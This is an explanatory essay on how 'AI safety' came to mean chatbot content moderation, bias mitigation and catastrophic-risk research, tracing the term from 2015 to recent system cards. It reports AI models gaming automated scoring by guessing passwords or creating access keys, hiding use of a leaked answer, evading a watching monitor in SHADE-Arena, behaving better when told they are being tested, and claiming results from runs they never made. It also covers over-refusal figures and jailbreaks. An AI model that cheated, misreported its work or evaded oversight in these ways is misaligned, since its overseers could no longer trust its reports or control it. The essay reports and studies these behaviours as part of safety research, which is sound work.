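# How "AI safety" came to mean both chatbot content moderation and catastrophic-risk research

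## Three kinds of work called AI safety

"AI safety" is a common name for efforts to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, but people disagree about which efforts it covers. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), looked at how researchers use the term and found no consensus on what makes a topic part of the field.

The term "AI safety" was once narrower, but since about 2022 it has covered at least three kinds of work. Content moderation means deciding which outputs a chatbot may give. It resembles what internet companies call trust and safety, the handling of abuse, hate speech and fraud on their platforms. Bias mitigation means measuring and reducing unfair differences in how a system treats or depicts groups of people. Catastrophic-risk research deals with very large-scale harms, such as those from weapons that kill great numbers of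 people or from AI systems that escape human control. Some of it concerns existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

A single document often covers all three. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude chatbots, released a model called Claude Fable 5.1 with a system card, a report on the tests a developer ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 200 pages long and has chapters on harmful requests, social stereotypes, biological weapons and cheating.

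Four requests to a new model of this sort show how the work differs:

- A user asks for a joke built around an ethnic slur.
- A manager asks for two job references and supplies identical notes for both. Only the employee's name differs.
- Someone asks for help producing a dangerous pathogen.
- An engineer sets a programming task that takes hours. An automatic test scores the result, and the easiest route to a high score is to cheat.

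### The joke, and how developers train a refusal

A chatbot begins as a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. After this training, it will continue almost any text, including jokes that use slurs, because its training text contained many of them. Developers then train it to decline such jokes in a stage called post-training.

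The work starts with a written policy. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the rules on what people may use Claude for. It also influences training, tests the model for harmful outputs and enforces the rules on live conversations. Even for jokes that use slurs, its policy writers have to decide which uses to allow, since a historian may need to quote a slur and a comedian may be writing about their own family. They also have to decide whether the model should refuse outright or offer a different joke.

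Developers then collect good replies to sample requests, including polite refusals, written by people or another AI model. They train the model to predict these replies, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. A few thousand good examples can greatly change a model's manner, but nobody can write an example for every request users will make.

In the next step, the model produces several answers to one request, and a human rater, or an AI model applying the written policy, marks which is better. Developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this helps because, on complicated language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Newer models also write out long reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this reasoning helps the company's models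 follow specific written policies.

These steps make a refusal very likely but don't guarantee it, and a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, can still get through. Developers therefore add a separate filter, called a classifier, that labels what goes into or comes out of the model. Anthropic compares its classifier for questions about nuclear weapons to an email spam filter. Government specialists supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic's policy and Safeguards teams used it to build the classifier, which separates worrying questions from ones about nuclear energy or medicine.

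Filters make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of an earlier version, describes filters that hand certain queries to a less capable model. These filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Developers combine imperfect measures because one may catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from a project chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth and finds that developers are adopting it across training, release and later monitoring.

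To test the refusals, Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time. On Anthropic's website, where standing instructions precede every conversation, the figure was 99.53%. Most of the drop from the previous release came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. The graders were deliberately strict and flagged many such answers, even when they discouraged drug use and plenty of public health workers would call them good advice.

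Refusing a harmless request is also an error. Anthropic tests for this with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, and its model refused none of them without the standing instructions and 0.34% with them. OpenAI also checks for needless refusals and for excessive or judgmental caveats.

The Safeguards team tests how the model handles the slur joke, and the model can fail by writing the joke or by refusing to help the historian. The harm from one bad answer is insult and hurt, plus some embarrassment for the company. Reasonable people disagree politically about the right answer because they have different views on offence, humour and who should set the rules.

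Content moderation also deals with harms more serious than offence. The same chapter of Anthropic's system card covers conversations about suicide, where one bad reply could contribute to a death. In long simulated conversations of this kind, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases without standing instructions and in 94% with them.

### The job references, and how testers measure bias

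The basic test for bias is to run the same prompt twice, changing only the name or the group, and compare the answers. For the job references, that might mean running the same notes under several hundred names and checking whether some names get shorter letters, or more praise for diligence and less for talent. One pair proves very little because a model's wording varies from run to run, but if a gap persists over hundreds of pairs, only the names can explain it.

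Anthropic reports its bias tests in the chapter on safeguards, next to the refusal tests. Both of the main bias tests work by comparison, though neither is strictly a name swap. One question in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, for example, describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. The story doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is "unknown", and a model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. A companion version adds a sentence that provides the answer. Fable 5.1 got 100% of the questions right without the added sentence and 89.9% with it.

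The other test covers politics, using 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides across 150 topics. Another Claude model grades whether both sides got answers of similar depth and quality. The model scored 98.3% without standing instructions. A grader from the same family of models may overlook biases it shares with the model it grades, so the score is more useful for comparing versions than for establishing neutrality.

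Developers reduce bias with much the same tools they use for refusals. They can filter hateful material out of the training text, reward even-handed answers during the rating stage, or begin every conversation with an instruction to be even-handed. They can also overcorrect. On the settled questions, Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype than when it would have contradicted one. The effect is small (a score of −0.91%, where zero means no lean), but "cannot be determined" is still the wrong answer, because the facts in the question settle it.

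In the reference-letter test, a model fails if its letters are consistently weaker for some names than for others. A weaker letter can lose someone a job, and a widely used model would repeat the same bias for very many applicants. There is little political disagreement about this case, as hardly anyone defends different letters for identical records. People agree less when the people being compared are not identical on paper. For example, they disagree about whether a requested picture of a group of engineers should match the present workforce or show an even mix. A swap test can't resolve that dispute because it is about values.

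### The long task, and tests for cheating and deception

Catastrophic-risk researchers study alignment, the problem of making a system do what its developers and users intend when nobody is checking each step. Although the programming task involves neither weapons nor human extinction, it bears on alignment because of how developers train models for long tasks. They let the model try, score the outcome automatically, and reinforce whatever led to a high score, even if that was cheating.

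Anthropic found this happening in some of its training tasks, which showed the model a login screen but supplied no password. The scoring favoured runs in which the model guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys to get past the screen. The company then built tasks that had not appeared in training and found that all its released models guessed at passwords in every run. The new model tampered more seriously in about 20% of runs. Anthropic audited all such tasks and temporarily withdrew around half of them from future training.

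Other tests check whether the model is honest about its work. In one, testers leave the solution to a programming problem in the files. The model used the leaked answer without telling the user in 70.1% of cases. In another, SHADE-Arena, testers instruct the model to carry out a harmful side task alongside its main one while a second AI model watches for suspicious behavior. The model succeeded undetected in 16 to 17% of attempts when the second model could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it could not. SHADE-Arena measures whether the model can deceive when instructed to. To test whether it would do so unprompted, Anthropic has an AI investigator put the model through roughly 4,100 simulated situations, some of which give it a chance to misbehave.

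All such evidence is limited because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that rewards cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the version released in November 2026, fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

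This is one reason researchers also study a model's internal workings. One of Anthropic's tools converts the numbers inside the model as it processes a word into an English description. In one session the model couldn't run code, but it wrote that its new version of a game opponent had won "in my runs". The tool's description of that moment referred to a made-up experiment. Such descriptions are themselves machine-generated, so this one suggests that the model invented the result but doesn't prove it.

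Most of the people doing this work are researchers, not policy staff. Anthropic publishes its findings on emerging risks through its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science groups. A model fails the programming task if it cheats to get its score or gives a false account of how it did so. The immediate damage is a faulty program. The larger worry is that organisations may come to rely heavily on such systems and give them access to sensitive things, and that a habit of getting round restrictions could then cause irreversible harm. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", after its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

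Few if any political groups want models to cheat, but people disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophic version of this behavior is and how much money and delay are justified to prevent it.

### The pathogen request belongs to two kinds

To the user, the pathogen request seems to be handled like the request for a slur joke. Both break a written policy, the model has learned to refuse both from ratings and example answers, and a filter sits in front of the model. Anthropic therefore tests the pathogen case as content moderation. A simulated user steers a long conversation towards biological weapons, and graders check whether the model keeps to the policy. When testers removed the outer safeguards, Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse on this test than the previous model in its class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports an improvement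 over Opus 5 on the same kind of conversation.

Both system cards also cover biological weapons in a separate chapter on catastrophic risk, where testers estimate how much the model could contribute if it did not refuse. They mostly use a version without the refusal training, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Specialists in virology and biological defence try to plan an attack with the model's help and rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). Their median rating for the Fable 5.1 generation was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. On a test of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts.

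Such test scores do not show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory, and reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more in the model's work. Anthropic still treats the model as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical degree make a known weapon. The company concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a new one.

That judgement about catastrophic risk then determines whose requests are refused, and content moderation enforces it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and are approved.

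The request therefore has two sets of testers, and things can go wrong in two ways: the model may give usable instructions, or the specialists may underestimate what information it can provide and leave the safeguards too loose. Either failure could lead to mass death. Almost nobody, whatever their politics, thinks a chatbot should help with such a request. People disagree about borderline questions, because a filter that blocks an attacker also blocks a vaccine researcher who asks something similar.

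### Safety and security in ordinary English

In everyday English, safety mostly means protection from accidents, as with a smoke alarm, while security means protection from people who intend harm, as with a burglar alarm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) argues that AI researchers should keep this distinction, and uses a message from Alice to Bob to show how protection against accidents can fail completely against an opponent. Alice can guard against noise on the line by attaching a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob calculates again on arrival. But Eve can change the message on purpose and attach a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

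The biased references and the cheating are safety problems by that standard, because nobody intended them. Tricking a model past its filters to get pathogen instructions is at least partly a security problem. Yet AI companies and governments have usually treated it as a safety problem, and Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 also counts preventing malicious use as safety. The slur joke doesn't fit well in either category. It wasn't an accident, since the user asked for it, and it didn't necessarily involve an attack. Lin and colleagues still list content moderation filters among the tools of AI safety, in the same paper that includes threats to human existence in AI safety.

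## How one term came to cover all three, 2015 to 2024

People worried about machines escaping human control for decades before anyone called the subject "AI safety". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most of the thinking before 2000 as speculation. More formal work began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky called the goal "Friendly AI", a system that is benevolent and, on the whole, good for humanity. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a mind much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, because interference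 would mean fewer paperclips.

It is unclear who first used the words "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who presented a paper on "artificial intelligence safety engineering" in 2011, but an award notice is weak evidence of first use. The record is much better for 2015, when the subject gained funding and a mainstream audience.

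### 2015: a name for people who worked on superintelligence

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter calls for work on making AI "robust and beneficial" and does not use the phrase "AI safety". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge used the phrase in a notice dated 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which says that "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed. The notice names Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, as AI safety researchers, and lists Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, among the scientists. "AI safety researcher" apparently meant someone who worked on superintelligence,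 as opposed to someone who built AI.

Elon Musk then gave $10 million, explaining that leading researchers were "saying that AI safety is important". By July the institute had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants. Its announcement was headlined *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but the projects it listed were varied. One, at MIRI, was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and getting AI systems to explain their decisions.

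Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, added $1,186,000 as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. It described AI safety research as a "nascent field" and was drawn to the grant partly because nobody had explicitly funded mainstream academic work on the subject before. Its staff welcomed the variety of research because they thought it was too early to know which kinds would matter.

The article that accompanied the open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is equally broad. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) list unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for driverless cars as short-term priorities, and machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks as a long-term one. They also warn that automation could widen income gaps along lines of race, class and gender. So the people who popularised the label cared most about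 superintelligence, but from the first year they attached it to a programme that funded other work too. None of the projects highlighted in the July announcement dealt with offensive language or discriminatory decisions.

### 2016: five problems for a cleaning robot

One of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy review the applications was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), set out a research agenda that other researchers still use as a reference point. Its six authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Their subject was accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, and they noted that public discussion often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of these. A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates the five problems:

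- **Negative side effects.** A robot that earns its reward only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess can disable its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
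- **Distributional shift.** Methods that worked in the place where the robot learned may do harm elsewhere, such as using harsh factory cleaning products in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) attributes side effects and reward hacking to giving a system the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designers know what they want but can't practically check for it often. The other two problems, unsafe exploration and distributional shift, come from the learning process. A modern model that cheats on an automatically scored programming task is reward hacking in the paper's sense.

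Some of the obvious fixes for these seemingly trivial examples lead back towards the older worry about control. If the designers penalise the robot for any change from the room's starting state, it will spare the vase, but it will also try to prevent anyone else from changing anything.

Amodei and colleagues played down this connection, writing that talk of superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision" and that it was usually better to discuss accidents as practical problems with current methods. Olah (2016) likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog.

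"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also separated its subject from bias research, though less firmly. The introduction expresses strong support for work on fairness, privacy and security but says the paper will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, a short list headed "Related Problems in Safety" includes fairness, privacy and abuse. The heading could mean that these problems are part of safety or only related to it. Offensive chatbots get half a sentence in the discussion of distributional shift, where one example of an overconfident system is a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as unproblematic.

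### Two fields with other names

Meanwhile, researchers who studied discrimination by computers were building their own field. They held workshops on "fairness, accountability and transparency" from 2014 and an annual conference from 2018. In *Gender Shades* (2018), one of the field's best-known papers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

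There was some friction between the camps. The White House held four symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, and Conn (2016) noted in a Future of Life Institute podcast how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Conn may have been more likely to notice this because the institute focused on the long term. By 2020 the division into "near-term" and "long-term" research was familiar enough that *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl, 2020) warned that it was ambiguous and hid the real differences in priorities.

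A few people already counted bias as a safety problem. In November 2018, *AI and safety*, a post to a mailing list for system-safety engineers, quoted a definition that divided safety into short, medium and long term. Short-term safety included "undesirable model bias" and data poisoning (tampering with the examples a system learns from). Medium-term safety was close to the 2016 list, and long-term safety was about superintelligence. This is the earliest clear case in this report of someone using "safety" for both bias and catastrophic-risk research.

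Trust and safety has a longer history, beginning in online shopping. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues report in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* that eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" in 1999 and in 2002 put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that looked for fraud. "Trust" meant trust between buyers, sellers and eBay, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* dates the term's emergence to between 1999 and 2010. The field now deals with child exploitation, suicide and self-harm, terrorism, hate speech, harassment, fraud and misinformation. By the mid-2010s, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the biggest social media companies each had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work.

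All of that concerned what people did to one another. Cryst and colleagues point out that when someone sends a threat through a messaging app, the app is working as intended and the message does the harm. With a language model, the company's own product writes the message.

### 2021 to 2023: language models and ChatGPT

By 2021 language models could write fluent text on almost any subject, and researchers began listing what could go wrong. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known list in December 2021 as *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. It has 21 risks in six groups, including discriminatory and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, and people placing too much trust in chatbots that seem human. The list covers both content moderation and bias mitigation, but the paper's title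 does not use the word "safety" for either.

In the same month, researchers at Anthropic arrived at a similar mixture, starting instead from alignment research. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Amanda Askell and colleagues, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that a harmless assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory and should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. A chatbot that people could insult, trick and argue with was a convenient system for studying alignment.

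The training method came from the same circle. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and others taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by having people watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one. They were partly addressing scalable oversight, because a good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to capture in a formula. The researchers also wrote a formula themselves, but it produced a less elegant backflip. In 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI used the same kind of comparison to train chatbots, including to refuse some requests. Alignment researchers had developed the method with much more powerful systems in mind, and it became the standard way to stop a model from writing slurs.

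Other researchers worried about advanced AI were widening their own lists of safety problems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, shared two authors with the 2016 paper. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that Hendrycks's paper defined safety more broadly than the earlier work, to include monitoring and effects on the systems around a model.

OpenAI's public statements show the meanings merging over about nine months. In July 2022 the company published *Reducing Bias and Improving Safety in DALL·E 2*, a post about its image generator. It described a change that made pictures of people more diverse when the prompt, such as "firefighter", did not specify race or gender. It also described better content filters and a ban on uploading realistic faces. The post covered both bias and safety, but OpenAI listed them separately in the title.

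ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI credited the release's "safety mitigations" with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, and said that a separate filter would warn about or block some "unsafe content". The company admitted that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. The millions of people who tried ChatGPT over the following weeks could therefore see AI safety for themselves, usually when the model refused a request. Other technology companies hurried to release competing products, in what Allyn (2024), reporting for NPR, calls an arms race.

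In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, with a system card. Its list of "observed safety challenges" includes:

- hate speech, advice on self-harm and other harmful content
- unfair depiction of groups and unequal quality of service
- help with conventional and unconventional weapons
- "risky emergent behaviors", such as making long-term plans and seeking power
- invented facts, privacy, cybersecurity, disinformation, economic disruption and users relying too much on the model

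For the item on power-seeking, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The model was not effective at this. The same document includes examples of the model's answers to requests for bigoted jokes. The most prominent AI company was now calling all three kinds of work "safety" in an official document. Three weeks later OpenAI published a page called *Our approach to AI safety*, which has sections on protecting children, privacy and factual accuracy.

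### Governments take up the word

The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its documents covered a wider range of risks than extinction, the subject many people remember it for. Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the discussion paper sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and placed bias, fairness and disruption to jobs under societal harms. The remit of the British AI Safety Institute, founded at the same time, included "biased outputs and reasoning", systemic discrimination and psychological effects as well as dangerous capabilities. After the summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

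The American version was broader still. President Biden had just signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and Wang (2024) finds in *Contesting AI Safety* that the order's idea of safety seems to extend from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. In a speech in London during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfake photographs. Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the mandate of the new American AI Safety Institute ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Both institutes have since changed their names.

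Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. This description seems to fit the executive order, because a civil rights lawyer and a biosecurity specialist could each find their own concerns in it.

### Google in early 2024

Google's Responsible Innovation team checked internal projects against the company's ethical principles for AI, while its trust and safety department handled abuse on Google's products. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that in early 2024 the company moved 90% of the Responsible Innovation team into trust and safety, and that the team's founder, Jen Gennai, left. Google's *Building for our AI future* confirms that the company had moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing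 AI. It also announced that the research division's Responsible AI teams would move to Google DeepMind to be closer to where the company builds its models.

Around the same time, Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature that could draw people. Within three weeks, users were circulating its pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google paused the feature on 22 February 2024, after critics including Musk had called the company "woke".

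The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, conceded in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He described two separate problems in passages quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

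The historical pictures were a failure of bias mitigation and the needless refusals one of content moderation, and neither involved catastrophic risk. Yet Albergotti reported two weeks later that decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show now counted as AI safety, and that advocates feared such incidents would hurt the whole AI safety movement. Gemini's pictures were also a much clearer target than a refused joke, because anyone could see they were wrong, whatever they thought of diversity.

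### Why the meanings merged

The people involved disagree about how this happened. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, denies there was a merger. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers and then trust-and-safety teams had laid the foundations, and that their work "always included a broad definition of safety". In Nelson's account, the British, who were interested in future advanced systems, were trying to narrow the term's meaning.

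Trust-and-safety teams were using the word "safety" well before 2015, and the 2015 grants covered weapons and jobs. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 research papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine would let people correct it.

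However, the review can't show what people meant by "AI safety". Its database search looked for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robust image recognition could qualify even if its authors didn't consider themselves safety researchers. It also left out online forums, where much of the discussion of extinction took place. "Trust and safety" is a different phrase with a different history. "Always" is also too strong, because in the documents of 2015 and 2016, "AI safety" means work on superintelligence or on accidents. Albergotti reports that until recently people who worked on algorithmic bias saw themselves in an entirely separate field. Nelson's own *Blueprint* lists protection from algorithmic discrimination separately from its principle on "safe and effective systems", although Wang reads the safety principle as covering bias too.

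David Krueger, an AI researcher who was later a founding research director at the British institute, thinks the widening began with the people who feared extinction. He believes they adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, like stopping driverless cars from crashing. Much of the record from those two years fits his account. Open Philanthropy wanted mainstream academics, and the 2016 paper and Olah's blog post both avoided speculation. When the Future of Life Institute announced its grants, in the week a new *Terminator* film came out, its president, Max Tegmark, said the film's scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

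Motive is harder to establish. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason for studying practical problems. They said the results would probably be useful against both short-term and long-term risks, and they may have meant it. A person can want to be respectable and also think that experiments on real systems are the best way to make progress. Krueger's account also covers only part of the change, the growth of "AI safety" from superintelligence to accidents in general. In the 2016 paper, Amodei and colleagues deliberately left fairness to others and barely mentioned offensive text.

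In Albergotti's article, Yudkowsky accuses bias researchers of mostly scorning the danger of extinction, and guesses that they are broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to stop that work. Some of them do scorn it, and some advocates certainly campaigned for a broader meaning. Fearnley and Habli quote a 2023 report in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition before the summit. They also quote an article in *Science* that year in which Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that safe AI must also protect human rights and democracy.

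But those appeals came after OpenAI had already put bias, slurs and bioweapons in one list of safety challenges, and after Anthropic's alignment researchers had made avoiding discrimination part of their definition of "harmless" in 2021. Neither company was trying to end research on extinction. Some bias researchers who took up the label weren't trying to redefine it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, took the 2016 paper's definitions of three problems and looked for real cases that matched them. Yudkowsky may be right about some people's motives, but a campaign by bias researchers can't have caused a change that AI companies had made first.

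Fearnley and Habli put more weight on the technology. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. Words can creep vertically, to milder cases, or horizontally, to new kinds of case. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It crept vertically when people applied it to unintended or one-off acts, and horizontally when they applied it to adults at work and messages online.

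They start from the engineering meaning of "safety", which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Engineers had mostly counted injury, death and severe psychological damage, and vertical creep added anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on chatbots. Horizontal creep added systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk, so in this history the people worried about extinction also arrived later. They think this happened largely because AI systems can do things that older machines could not, such as hold an intimate conversation or repeat the same bias across many employers.

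Fearnley and Habli call existential risk a new kind of harm, even though human extinction is surely the most extreme harm to human health, because the worry extends to people losing their autonomy and their ability to create value. A bigger difficulty, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that they compare two vocabularies as well as two periods. Aircraft engineers never used "safety" to cover superintelligence, but "AI safety" in CSER's notice of January 2015 meant little else. Existential risk can therefore be a late addition to "safety" and still be the original meaning of "AI safety". Most of their examples also date from 2022 or later, which makes them better evidence that the meaning is now broad than of when it broadened.

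The sequence of documents does support their main point about technology. In 2016 a Go program could not produce offensive speech, and a loan-scoring program could not explain how to make a pathogen, so different people worried about different systems. A large language model could do all of these things, and from 2021 one company, and often one team, had to deal with them in a single product before its release. The term's decisive widening, from accidents to bias and offensive speech, appears in documents from those years. Krueger's is the best explanation for the earlier, smaller widening of 2015 and 2016.

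Companies could have used a term other than "safety" for the new technology. DeepMind's researchers used "ethical and social risks", and "trust and safety" was also available. One likely reason companies chose "safety" is that the people who built the training methods already used the word. Amodei, Christiano and John Schulman all co-wrote the 2016 paper and worked at OpenAI, where Schulman later helped lead the work on ChatGPT. They had been calling their research "safety" for years when it proved useful for stopping a chatbot from telling racist jokes. This explanation is an inference from who worked where, because the way the name spread is not documented.

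## The case for one broad meaning

Some philosophers and policy researchers think "AI safety" should cover all of its current meanings. In their view, it includes both stopping a chatbot from writing weaker job references for people with certain names and stopping it from helping with a pathogen, because both prevent harm from AI systems.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most detailed argument for a single broad meaning. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition applies regardless of how large the harm is, whether the system exists yet, or what methods the researchers use.

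The definition leaves some things out. Some people may think we are owed an explanation of decisions about us even if explaining them prevents no harm. Others want justice for people AI has already hurt, or hope to use AI to create new forms of political representation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider all of this worthwhile but don't count it as safety work unless it also aims to reduce harm.

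They say they aren't interested in terminology for its own sake. A field's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians consult, so a narrow meaning could leave useful people out.

### The definition people give and the one they apply

Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers don't follow it in practice. The two use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between the concept people believe they are using (the "manifest" concept) and the one that determines how they apply a word (the "operative" concept). For example, an employer may say that "qualified" means able to do the job, but interview only graduates of three universities.

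They think that, in practice, "AI safety" often covers only catastrophes caused by future systems. Wikipedia's article defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", then said it was particularly concerned with existential risk. A well-known introduction by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, starts from the worry that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

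Some of this evidence is weak. A field can be particularly concerned with one danger and still include others, and Ngo was writing about "AGI safety", the safety of AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini have to argue that Ngo meant the whole field by that term. But the gap they describe was real. Bias researchers long saw their field as separate, as Albergotti reported.

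They discuss a second restriction, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the hazards of a machine, estimate how likely each one is and find ways to reduce the risk. On the strict version of this view, work counts as AI safety only if it uses engineering methods.

### Which concept would be best to have

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety would be best, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They think a good concept should explain why the research that everyone already calls AI safety belongs to one field, and should help reduce the harm AI causes.

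AI safety researchers include philosophers who ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and programmers who build detectors for unusual inputs. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, they share the aim of preventing harm. Limiting the term to engineering would exclude the philosophers, and limiting it to future catastrophes would exclude much of the accepted technical work, because most experiments use existing models and most techniques apply to mild and severe harms alike.

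They add that a narrow meaning hides shared causes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such material. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar problems. Researchers who study how misinformation distorts elections already know something about how AI could permanently deprive people of political power.

This argument is good for its own examples, but it doesn't extend to every case. Models learn to cheat on programming tasks because of automatic scoring, so removing hateful or dangerous text from the training data wouldn't help.

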